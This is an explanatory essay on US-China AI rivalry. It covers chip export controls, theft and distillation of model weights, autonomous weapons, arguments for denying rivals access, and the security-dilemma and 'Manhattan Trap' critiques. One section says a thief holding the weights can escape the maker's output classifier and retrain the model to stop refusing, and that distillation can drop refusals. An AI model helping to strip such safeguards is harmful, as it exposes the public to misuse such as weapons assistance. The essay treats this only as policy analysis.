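# Export controls, stolen AI models and the fear of robot soldiers

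## What is being guarded, and what is feared

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a commercial product that also has military uses, and the governments and companies that lead in it limit who may have it. The United States has export controls that require a licence to send its most powerful AI chips to China. American AI companies keep their best models on their own computers and sell only access to them. One of several motives for both practices is the fear that a rival state, above all China, would steal or copy an advanced system and turn it into weapons, including weapons that fight without human direction. Critics reply that this fear, and the secrecy and restrictions it leads to, speed up the arms race that the people who have this fear want to prevent.

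### Weights, access, chips and methods

The companies guard the file containing an AI model's weights more closely than anything else. A model of the kind behind a chatbot is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result into an output such as the next word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, a program compares the model's output with the desired one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process over trillions of words. Nearly everything the model has learned is stored in the final values of the weights.

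Finding those values is far more expensive than copying them. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, put the planned spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026 alone. Developing a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached at a given time, takes data centres on that scale and years of research, including failed experiments. The finished file can fit on a portable hard drive. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, published a model in December 2024 with 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each.

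People do move models by hand. In 2025, according to the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. They carried training data on hard drives, 15 to a suitcase, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model in Malaysia and fly home with it.

Someone who holds a model's weights can do more with it than a customer who only has access to it. Most leading American models are available only by subscription or through an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the maker's computers. The customer receives answers but not the weights, and the maker can record the requests, refuse some of them and close the account. Someone who has the weights and suitable computers is not bound by these controls. That person can run the model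 on a network closed to outsiders and train it further, for instance to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Some makers deliberately allow this by publishing open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and they cannot recall the copies once they have spread. Many Chinese labs release their models this way, as Chan told the committee.

Access alone permits one kind of copying, called distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

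Weights are useless without chips to run them. DeepSeek's 671 gigabytes would not fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory in a typical server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies at once, takes far more chips. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also attributes part of recent progress to letting models use more computing power while they work out an answer, so a holder with few chips gets less out of the same weights. But the holder can rent chips instead of buying them. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated that machines rented abroad supply roughly a fifth of China's computing power for AI. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the share at nearly a quarter, according to Hindustan Times'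 *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

Another guarded asset is the knowledge of how to train such a model, which can spread without any theft of files. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed some of the ways this happens: researchers gossip, change employers, and reconstruct a rival's innovation from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information to go on. A rival with training methods and chips can build new models, whereas stolen weights give it a single model that becomes outdated as better ones are developed.

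### The fear as a chain of claims

Stated in full, the fear about AI and robot soldiers consists of five claims, each of which depends on the one before.

1. **A rival can take the system.** It steals the weights, or it approximates the model by distillation. How hard theft would be depends on the lab's defences, which RAND, an American research institute, grades on a scale from SL1 to SL5.
2. **It can run the system.** It has enough chips of its own, or can rent or smuggle them, to put the model to work on a useful scale.
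3. **It can turn the system to military use.** In China's case the usual argument points to military-civil fusion, the policy of making civilian technology available to the armed forces. Interest certainly exists. Some Chinese papers deal with ways to distil models without detection, and the Jamestown Foundation, another Washington research institute, traced much of this work to researchers affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
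4. **The result would include autonomous weapons.** The model, or something built with its help, would end up directing machines that find and attack targets themselves.
5. **Those weapons would change the balance of power.** They would work well enough, and exist in large enough numbers, to alter what the rival could win or threaten, even after other states had responded.

Later sections test these five claims. A reader can find each one likely and still doubt that all five are true. If, for illustration, each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent.

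A state could also use a stolen model for cyberattacks, which is a reason to guard model weights even if they never lead to robot soldiers. But guarding weights may not prevent robot soldiers, because a state could build autonomous weapons from its own software or from models that anyone can download.

### Three contests under one name

The "AI race" between the United States and China covers at least three contests, with different competitors and different ways of measuring who is ahead, though politicians and journalists often speak of it as a single race.

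The race to build the most capable models is mainly between companies, and outsiders follow it through tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning. It has no agreed finish line. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, has argued that firm action by the US and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a December 2026 essay, Qian writes that nobody he asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough.

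The contest for chips involves designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, the factories that make their products, and the suppliers of memory and chipmaking machines. It is measured by how much computing power each side can produce or buy. Armed forces and arms makers compete over autonomous weapons largely in secret, and no public index tracks that contest.

A country can succeed in one of these and not in the others. Chan argued that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, than about cheap models, wide adoption and AI in physical products. He expected American firms to struggle to match China's capacity to mass-produce robots, even though American frontier models were ahead. Qian complains that people debating AI in Washington lump such things together, treating an advantage in electricity or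 downloads as evidence that China is about to overtake the US at the frontier, and official ambitions as achievements.

The military phrase "arms race" adds further confusion. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that scholars in this field tend to reject the phrase for AI competition as a whole, because they see AI as a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, not a specific weapon system. Many of them prefer "technology race".

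Whether competition in AI counts as an arms race has practical consequences. Two states that agree to build fewer warheads give up only military strength, because warheads have no civilian customers, but states that agree to build weaker AI models also give up medical research, software and revenue. A company that trains a larger model is not arming itself against anyone by doing so, although a foreign defence ministry may see it that way. The objection to calling this competition an arms race is weaker if some future model would by itself confer decisive military strength, as several of the strategists in Hatz's review suppose. The objection also does not apply to the contest for autonomous weapons. Hatz notes that scholars accept that a wider technology race could contain an arms race in military AI.

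### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses much the same definition, and applies it even where a human supervisor could step in and stop the attack. The definition depends on who picks the target, so the machine's shape and its intelligence in other respects don't matter.

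With a remotely operated weapon, a person chooses the target and fires from a distance. In 2007 the US Army sent three small tracked robots called SWORDS to Iraq, each with a machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired by remote control. A semi-autonomous weapon performs some steps itself but attacks only what a person has chosen. The gunner of a Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, locks it onto a particular tank, and the missile steers itself there after launch. The Israeli Harpy is autonomous because no person approves the particular radar it attacks. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles, searches for radar signals and dives onto a source that matches its programming.

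Engineers developed the Harpy in the late 1980s without anything like a modern AI model. Making a weapon that can attack a narrow class of target on its own, such as a radar that broadcasts its position, is therefore old and fairly easy. Telling a soldier from a farmer in a ruined street is much harder, and better AI might matter there. A robot soldier, meaning a ground robot on legs, wheels or tracks built for combat tasks, may be autonomous or controlled by a person. Films of armed machines, including those that the Chinese military has shown, seldom make clear which.

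### How far apart the two countries are

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one scale. Epoch AI reports that, by this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Other testers have reached similar estimates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in 2026, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, from July 2026. The testers disagree more about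 the trend than about the size of the gap. CAISI saw the gap widening and the British institute saw it shrinking, while The Decoder pointed to a third index on which it had hardly changed.

Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, put the scores of the top American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart and called the gap largely closed, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. But a small difference in scores can still take months to make up.

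All these comparisons cover only models that the public can use. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) adds about two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. In late November, after Washington had tightened its chip rules, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months. Six to eight months is a fair summary of the lag for released models at the end of 2026.

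That number also limits what the PLA could gain by stealing an American model. The PLA can already use the best Chinese models, so a stolen American one would add only the difference between the two, and that difference shrinks as Chinese labs advance. A thief who took an unreleased model would gain more.

The gap in computing power is much greater. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated on 27 October 2026, using customs records and production data, that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of roughly seven to one. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio between the two countries at 16 to one. ChinaTalk, drawing on the Institute for Progress, uses that figure more narrowly, to compare the top American labs with the Chinese labs, including the capacity that Chinese labs rent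 abroad.

Individual data centres and chipmakers show the same imbalance. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, and estimated its capacity at about 7 percent of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. National totals are much less certain than these comparisons suggest. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's supply of computing power at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips, but gave that figure as accurate only to within a factor of ten.

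Chinese models are only months behind partly because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last, so a large advantage in chips produces only a modest lead in time. According to ChinaTalk's summary of its work, the Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling. The institute estimates that distillation removes about 6.5 months of that lead, as if the Chinese labs had four times the chips they really have. The evidence for that estimate is thin and comes in part from DeepSeek's own distillation experiments. Chan also wants unauthorised distillation stopped, but doubts that it fully explains the progress of Chinese labs and credits them with real innovations that American researchers recognise.

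## The case for denying rivals access

Those who want to keep advanced AI from China support export controls on chips and much stronger protection for the weights and research methods of American labs. In April 2026 Senator Banks, an Indiana Republican, published letters asking nine AI companies how they guard against Chinese espionage and whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Two men from the industry have set out the reasoning most fully. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the book-sized manuscript *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024). In one chapter he urges the US to lock down its labs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has defended chip controls in a series of essays since January 2025.

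The case for denying rivals access combines three arguments, about a rival's armed forces, the time needed to make AI safe, and the restrictions that a thief can remove from a model. These arguments rest on different premises, so a reader may accept one and reject the others.

### Civilian AI and a rival's armed forces

The military argument begins with Amodei's forecast that AI companies will build systems smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, and run so many of them that a data centre would hold the equivalent of a country of geniuses. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines 100 million of these geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to weapons research and 10 million to making drones. He writes that a nation even three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

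The first danger Amodei describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is autonomous weapons. He thinks millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled by an onboard AI and all coordinated by a stronger one, could form "an unbeatable army" and could also hold down a dictator's own population. Autocrats now need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In this account, much of powerful AI's contribution is to design better drones, speed up their manufacture and make them harder to jam, so the fear does not depend on anyone installing a stolen chatbot in a robot.

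The argument also depends on a link between a rival's companies and its army. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes two. The PLA seeks American chips for its own systems, probably through third-party distributors, and it adopts models that Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, have trained on American chips. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that if a Chinese lab copies abilities from an American model through distillation, military-civil fusion gives the PLA a way to obtain them. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that attributes much of China's apparent progress to such copying.

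Even if the US and China had equally good AI, China might gain more from it militarily. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei thought China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and he pointed to its large industrial base. He therefore wanted to stop China from getting the millions of chips that he expected the most powerful systems to require. He argued that China would become a second AI power if it got them, and that otherwise the US and its allies would be the only one, at least for a time.

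Bresnick expects less from chip controls. He calls them "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time" and thinks smuggling will continue. He also concedes that several military uses of AI, particularly computer vision, do not necessarily need advanced chips. This matters for robot soldiers because many autonomous weapons would use computer vision to find their targets. On his evidence, the case for chip controls is stronger where the PLA wants large models to combine intelligence reports or advise commanders than where it wants a machine to recognise a tank.

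One objection is that a country with nuclear weapons need not fear a drone army, since it can threaten to retaliate. Amodei replies that powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines, attack the satellites that detect launches, or let an aggressor take over a country so gradually that no moment clearly justified a nuclear response. He grants that none of this may prove feasible but argues that the stakes are too high to rely on that. This is a reason to take precautions, but it doesn't establish how much a government should give up for them. Another objection is that each side will find defences against the other's weapons. Amodei answers that only comparably powerful AI could produce such defences, so the outcome would still depend on who has the better AI.

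### A lead as time for safety

Aschenbrenner mainly argues that a lab may spend years and billions of dollars getting ahead, but an intruder who copies its weights catches up the same day. In Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, he worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before such models begin to improve one another very quickly. China could put the copy to work at once, and "any lead the US had would vanish," he writes.

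He values the lead partly because it would let the US slow down. With a lead of one to two years, a careful developer could spend an extra six months on alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. It could use the systems for defensive work first, and officials would have time to think. If the lead is only one to two months, he expects both sides to race ahead and skip precautions, and he considers such a close race the most dangerous outcome.

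Aschenbrenner worried even more about the theft of methods than of weights. In 2024 he thought that stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would do little for China, but that the techniques being developed at the time would shape every later model. He estimated that keeping those techniques secret could give the US as large an advantage as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. His rough estimate for chip controls was that they made computing about three times as expensive for Chinese labs. By these estimates, the US was working hard to restrict chips while leaving something more valuable unprotected.

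He proposes drastic security measures. Data centres would have no connection to outside networks and would be guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for secret material, under constant monitoring, and would have less freedom to leave. He accepts that this would slow research but prefers an American programme running at 90 percent of its speed to one that loses everything it discovers. He wants the government to step in because no company will accept the delay alone. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion, although Arnold has written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does. He would confine the strictest rules, including security clearances and state secrecy, to the highest-risk models and leave most AI development unregulated.

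Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Chinese models are still only months behind American ones, whereas he expected a gap of years if the labs kept their secrets. Leaks would explain this, but so would distillation, published research and good work by Chinese engineers. He also expected Washington to become much more protective than it did. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that looser export controls and the labs' commercial deals depart from the security response Aschenbrenner foresaw.

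The argument also assumes that whoever holds the lead will use it to work on safety. A lab that is seven months ahead of DeepSeek may be only weeks ahead of another American lab, which would overtake it if it paused for six months. In Aschenbrenner's plan, the government would take over the leading labs, so a single project would hold the lead and could choose to use it for safety. The government has not done this. Unless it does, or the companies agree to slow down together, better security will help preserve the lead over China, but no American lab will be free to use that time for safety.

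### Restrictions that a thief can remove

AI companies build restrictions into their products because a model that helps chemists might also help someone make a poison. Amodei reports that Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested its models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to making biological weapons. The company trains its models to refuse requests for help with such weapons. It also runs a classifier, a separate program that checks the model's outputs and blocks dangerous ones. For some models, the classifier adds close to 5 percent to the cost of answering users.

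Someone who steals the weights avoids both safeguards, because the classifier stays on Anthropic's computers and further training can make the model stop refusing. Situational Awareness treats theft as a safety problem "even besides national competition", because a terrorist group or a rogue state could do whatever it wanted with a stolen model.

Distillation may also weaken restrictions on use. A developer who trains a model on another model's answers can leave out the refusals. Just Security cites academic and industry research suggesting that distilled models can keep substantial abilities while losing some of these restrictions. The developer may then publish the weights.

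This argument is weaker whenever someone publishes a model nearly as good as the guarded ones. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. A criminal who can download Kimi K3 has less reason to steal Claude. Lab security still protects the lead that the best guarded model has over the best published one. That lead may be large for a particular skill, such as hacking, even when overall test scores are close.

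### What spies gained from the atomic bomb

The case for secrecy draws on the history of nuclear weapons, and Situational Awareness recounts one episode. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi, working in New York, found that graphite might slow neutrons in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard begged him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite early in 1941 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Aschenbrenner writes that the Germans, with no American result to check against, turned to scarce heavy water, which doomed their project.

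In the historian Mark Walker's less dramatic account, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities had spoiled Bothe's measurement and told the army. The army judged that pure enough graphite would cost too much and stayed with heavy water. If that is right, Fermi's silence mattered less than Germany's unwillingness to pay for a large project. Secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov. In 1942 he noticed that American work on fission had disappeared from the journals, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

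Soviet espionage is a better test of how much theft helps, because the spies succeeded. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, independently passed on information too. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

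Estimates of the time this saved mostly fall between one and two years. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put it at at least 18 months. *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway's standard history of the Soviet project, estimates one to two years. The Soviet designers' next bomb, their own design, was lighter and nearly twice as powerful. It worked in September 1951, which suggests they might have needed about two more years without the American design. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, which implies a larger saving, but part of the difference came from the CIA's misjudgment of Soviet industry.

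Historians disagree about how much time the stolen bomb design saved the Soviet Union because they disagree about what held its project back. If design was the main obstacle, the theft saved all the time Soviet scientists would have spent inventing their own. It saved much less if the obstacle was uranium, because they couldn't build the bomb until uranium-fuelled reactors had made enough plutonium. The Soviet Union was very short of uranium in 1945. The project's leader, Igor Kurchatov, later said that about 100 tons of uranium compounds found in defeated Germany had saved a year. Soviet scientists also spent time rechecking the stolen information, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the police chief in charge of the project, suspected that it might be a trick.

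Computing power is to AI roughly what plutonium is to nuclear weapons. A country that steals a frontier model but lacks the chips to run many copies is like one that has a bomb design but no plutonium. But stolen weights work immediately, while Soviet engineers needed four years to build a bomb from Fuchs's description. Stolen weights also become outdated faster. A bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city today, whereas a two-year-old AI model is cheap and outclassed. Stealing weights may therefore save a rival more time at first than Fuchs did, but the advantage may fade within months unless the stolen model can help build the next one.

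### Hostile rivals, careless rivals and short leads

The military argument for denying a rival better AI depends on having some reason to fear that the rival might use force or threats. It does not require proof that China intends to, since governments cannot read each other's intentions and those intentions can change.

The argument that a lead gives labs time to test their models properly applies to any rival in a hurry, whatever its intentions. Suppose a Chinese lab had no military ties and wished the world well, but took fewer precautions than its American competitors. If it obtained their best model, they would still lose the time they need to test the next one properly. The same would be true if a French lab or another company in San Francisco stole the model. The argument therefore supports guarding the labs against everyone, not just China. It also gives the leader a reason to share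 safety research with its rivals, because a careless competitor becomes less dangerous if it learns to be careful.

The safeguards argument applies even if the thief wouldn't misuse the model but can't keep the file safe. A government that stole a model for its own scientists might lose it to criminals or to one of its own employees. This risk is a reason for better security at the labs, but a weak one for chip controls, because a small group looking for help with one attack needs few chips.

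A short lead limits all three arguments. If the lead is seven months, perfect security protects about seven months of advantage, and Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would use up nearly all of it. Armies take years to buy and adopt new weapons, so getting a better model seven months later would make little difference to how many robots a country could send to war. Denial might still give software companies a few months to fix weaknesses before a rival's model can find them.

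Amodei and Aschenbrenner answer that a short lead could grow. Amodei wrote that once AI systems help to make smarter ones, a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Suppose AI took over most AI research and progress became five times faster. A country seven months behind would then lack advances that would have taken 35 months at the old pace, close to the three-year gap that Amodei compares to swordsmen facing Marines. But the lead would have to last through the acceleration, and a rival could steal the model that does the research, or make the same discovery a few months later and speed up too.

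Much of the case therefore depends on whether AI will soon improve itself rapidly. If it will, there is good reason to guard even a small lead. Denying access would still delay rivals by several months at a time if progress is steady, which may be worth having but would not decide who dominates the world.

### Their reply to the charge of provoking a race

Critics say the policy helps create the danger it is supposed to reduce. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that by presenting AI as a contest for national survival, Aschenbrenner makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Shepard and Eastland reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors that threaten its business, and that Amodei has denied it. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to check his estimates against those of people without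 a commercial stake, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

One reply to the charge that export controls provoke a race is that China was already trying to make its own chips. Bresnick points out that Chinese leaders identified their dependence on foreign chips as a weakness more than a decade ago and have spent heavily on reducing it. They know that the US could cut off supplies at any time, so in his view selling them chips today would not persuade them to stop. Strict controls would add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency but would slow its progress in AI.

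Aschenbrenner replies that the pressure to rush is greatest when the race is close. If China can steal every advance, he argues, the US can never risk slowing down, but if it can't, the US has time to be careful. This reverses the critics' argument. Its strength depends on whether the country behind gives up or takes greater risks to catch up. Researchers have built formal models of that choice, which belong with the critics' case.

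Amodei adds that he wants to deny China military dominance, not the medical and scientific benefits of AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips with each other, withhold them from adversaries and admit new members that met the coalition's standards. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," he writes. Rozen (2026) reported in August, in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, that Amodei had also signed a letter urging the US government to support international work on tools for managing the pace of AI development.

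These replies answer the claim that China would have stayed out of the contest if Washington had left it alone, but they do less to reassure Beijing. Amodei hoped in 2025 that chip controls might give the US and its allies "a commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage", and a year later he wrote that democracies must match and outclass autocracies militarily. The coalition he proposes would produce AI-powered drones for its own defence. A Chinese planner who shared his beliefs about the power of AI would conclude that China must prevent this. Membership would not settle the planner's fears either, because members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and Amodei regards China's present government as the one most likely to practise it.

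## The case that fear and denial drive the race

A Chinese planner who reads American plans for a lasting lead, and concludes that China must prevent one, faces a security dilemma. In the standard account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. States seldom have an option like a householder's window bars, which alarm only burglars. Critics of denial think chip controls, locked-down labs and talk of dominance make the dilemma worse. They argue that such measures frighten China into the effort Americans fear, and that China's response then seems to prove the Americans right.

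### When precautions look like threats

One of Jervis's examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to protect its shipping, but any such fleet could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought the British were right that Germany had built its fleet against them, but that they often overlooked what their own fleet could do to Germany.

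Suspicion alone can lead two states to arm even if both would rather not. Jervis explains this with Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that another will run after a rabbit is better off chasing one himself, since he will go hungry if he stays and the other leaves. Disarmament corresponds to the stag and arms to the rabbit.

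According to Jervis, two conditions determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether attack is easier than defence. If it is, a state must spend more than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, and in a crisis whoever strikes first gains. The other is whether forces meant for defence look different from forces meant for attack. A line of forts cannot invade anyone, so a state that builds only forts shows its neighbours that they are safe. Tanks can defend a country or overrun one. The two conditions give four combinations:

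| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first | A security dilemma, but a milder one, because states can afford to react slowly |
| **They look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, and an aggressor's purchases give warning | "Doubly stable" |

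Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case, largely because its leaders were wrong about the first condition. They expected a short war that would reward the attacker, and their armies planned and mobilised accordingly. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. A false belief that AI will give one side a decisive advantage could do similar damage.

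AI fits the second condition well. A data centre that trains a model to read X-rays looks the same from a satellite as one that trains a model to plan air strikes, and the same building may do both. A rival's strength in AI is also harder to measure than the strength of its fleet was. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that people can count planes and missiles but not AI, and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often misleading.

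Whether AI favours the attacker is much less clear. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who expect it to help states find enemy submarines or design new biological weapons, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power. If Fearon is right, AI belongs in the upper right of the table, a situation Jervis thought was usual in history and one that careful governments can live with. But officials who share Amodei's view of what a lead in AI could do in war will act as if they were in the upper left.

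A peaceful government also cannot easily prove that it is peaceful. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence look different and neither has the advantage. AI does not meet the first condition. A government that wanted to reassure its rival would have to give up computing power or models that its civilians also use.

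The security dilemma explains conflict between states that would both be content with the status quo, so it does not fit a state that wants to take something. Jervis notes that Britain and France concluded from the First World War that overreacting to German arms could cause a needless conflict, so they responded mildly in the 1930s, when Germany did intend to expand. Anyone who applies the theory to China has to judge its aims, especially towards Taiwan. A country can also be both frightened and ambitious, in which case restraint by the United States would remove only part of its reason to arm.

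### How Washington stopped telling companies from the army

Whether Americans can tell China's civilian AI from its military AI depends on China as well as on the technology. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, observes that Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips has troubled Washington less than China's technological rise. According to Kot, a country's technology looks more threatening when the state has more power to direct private companies and when civilian and military industry work more closely together. Both make it harder for a foreign government to trust that a chip sold to a shop or a university will stay there.

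American policy has changed along with these features. In the 1980s Washington wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union, so it sold China torpedoes and artillery-locating radar. After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, the United States stopped selling it arms but continued to sell technology to Chinese civilians. Its rule was to approve exports for civilian use and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. Market reforms in the 1990s made the rule look workable, because Chinese companies seemed to be growing more independent of the state. As late as 2020, $22.6 billion of American exports to China involved controlled technology with both civilian and military uses, and about 98 percent of it was exported without a licence.

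Under Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, the government pushed civilian companies to supply the army and tightened the Communist Party's hold on business. American officials responded by adding companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. By Kot's count, the number of Chinese entries that officials justified by military use in China rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. Listing companies one at a time was slow, and a banned company could reappear under another name. In October 2022 Washington adopted controls on advanced chips that applied to every buyer in China.

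This history supports the critics in one respect. The policy began because Americans could not separate Chinese civilian work from military work, but it may make the two harder to separate. Because the rule covers the whole country, a Chinese company gains no access to chips by refusing army contracts, so it has one less incentive to keep civilian and military work apart.

A Chinese official has little more reason to regard OpenAI as purely civilian than an American official has to regard Huawei that way. Kot cites scholars who find that public and private institutions are more closely linked in American defence research than in Chinese defence research, and that Beijing has seen the American system as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s. American AI companies that once turned down military work have also increasingly accepted it.

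Kot warns against relying too heavily on a single case, and the same events fit a simpler explanation. Relations between the two governments worsened for many reasons, and a government that distrusts another will both suspect the other's companies and restrict trade with them. Kot notes that Washington's listing of Huawei in 2019 was partly due to bargaining over trade. The sales of the 1980s also show that blurred lines between civilian and military industry cause alarm only when the buyer is already a rival. At most, then, the blurring explains why restrictions became so broad, but not the rivalry itself.

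### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this reasoning to the most ambitious American proposals. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in secret and which a commission of the US Congress proposed in 2024 as a model for developing advanced AI. Those who want to race assume that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. The paper accepts both premises for the sake of argument, then argues that they make racing extremely dangerous.

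The trap is that good security protects the American project from theft but gives China a reason to attack it. If China can steal the results, it keeps pace at American expense. If it cannot, it faces the prospect of permanent military inferiority and may attack or sabotage American data centres before the system is ready.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack an American superintelligence project, and reject them all. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The Americans might hide their progress, but a project of that size would be visible in its electricity use, buildings and supply chains. Or China might think it could win the race, but that would require a race so close that the Americans had no spare time for safety.

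The first half of the trap, that China could keep pace by stealing models, is too simple. Stolen weights soon become outdated, so China would have to keep stealing or build its own models from stolen methods, and either way it would have fewer chips. Theft would reduce China's disadvantage but not eliminate it. By the paper's own logic, China is also less desperate if it can steal models, and so has less reason to attack.

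Doubts about the second half are stronger. Rendall and colleagues share much of Katzke and Futerman's worry about racing, but they give several reasons why a preventive attack might not come. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not stop a large programme. Bombing data centres would mean going to war with a nuclear power over activity that appears harmless. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to military force. This is weak evidence about what governments would do, because players in a game do not risk their own cities.

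Sabotage short of war is more plausible than a missile strike. A government could damage power supplies, corrupt training data or recruit an employee, and deny having done so. Such sabotage might delay a project by months at modest risk, which would matter if the project's lead were also only months.

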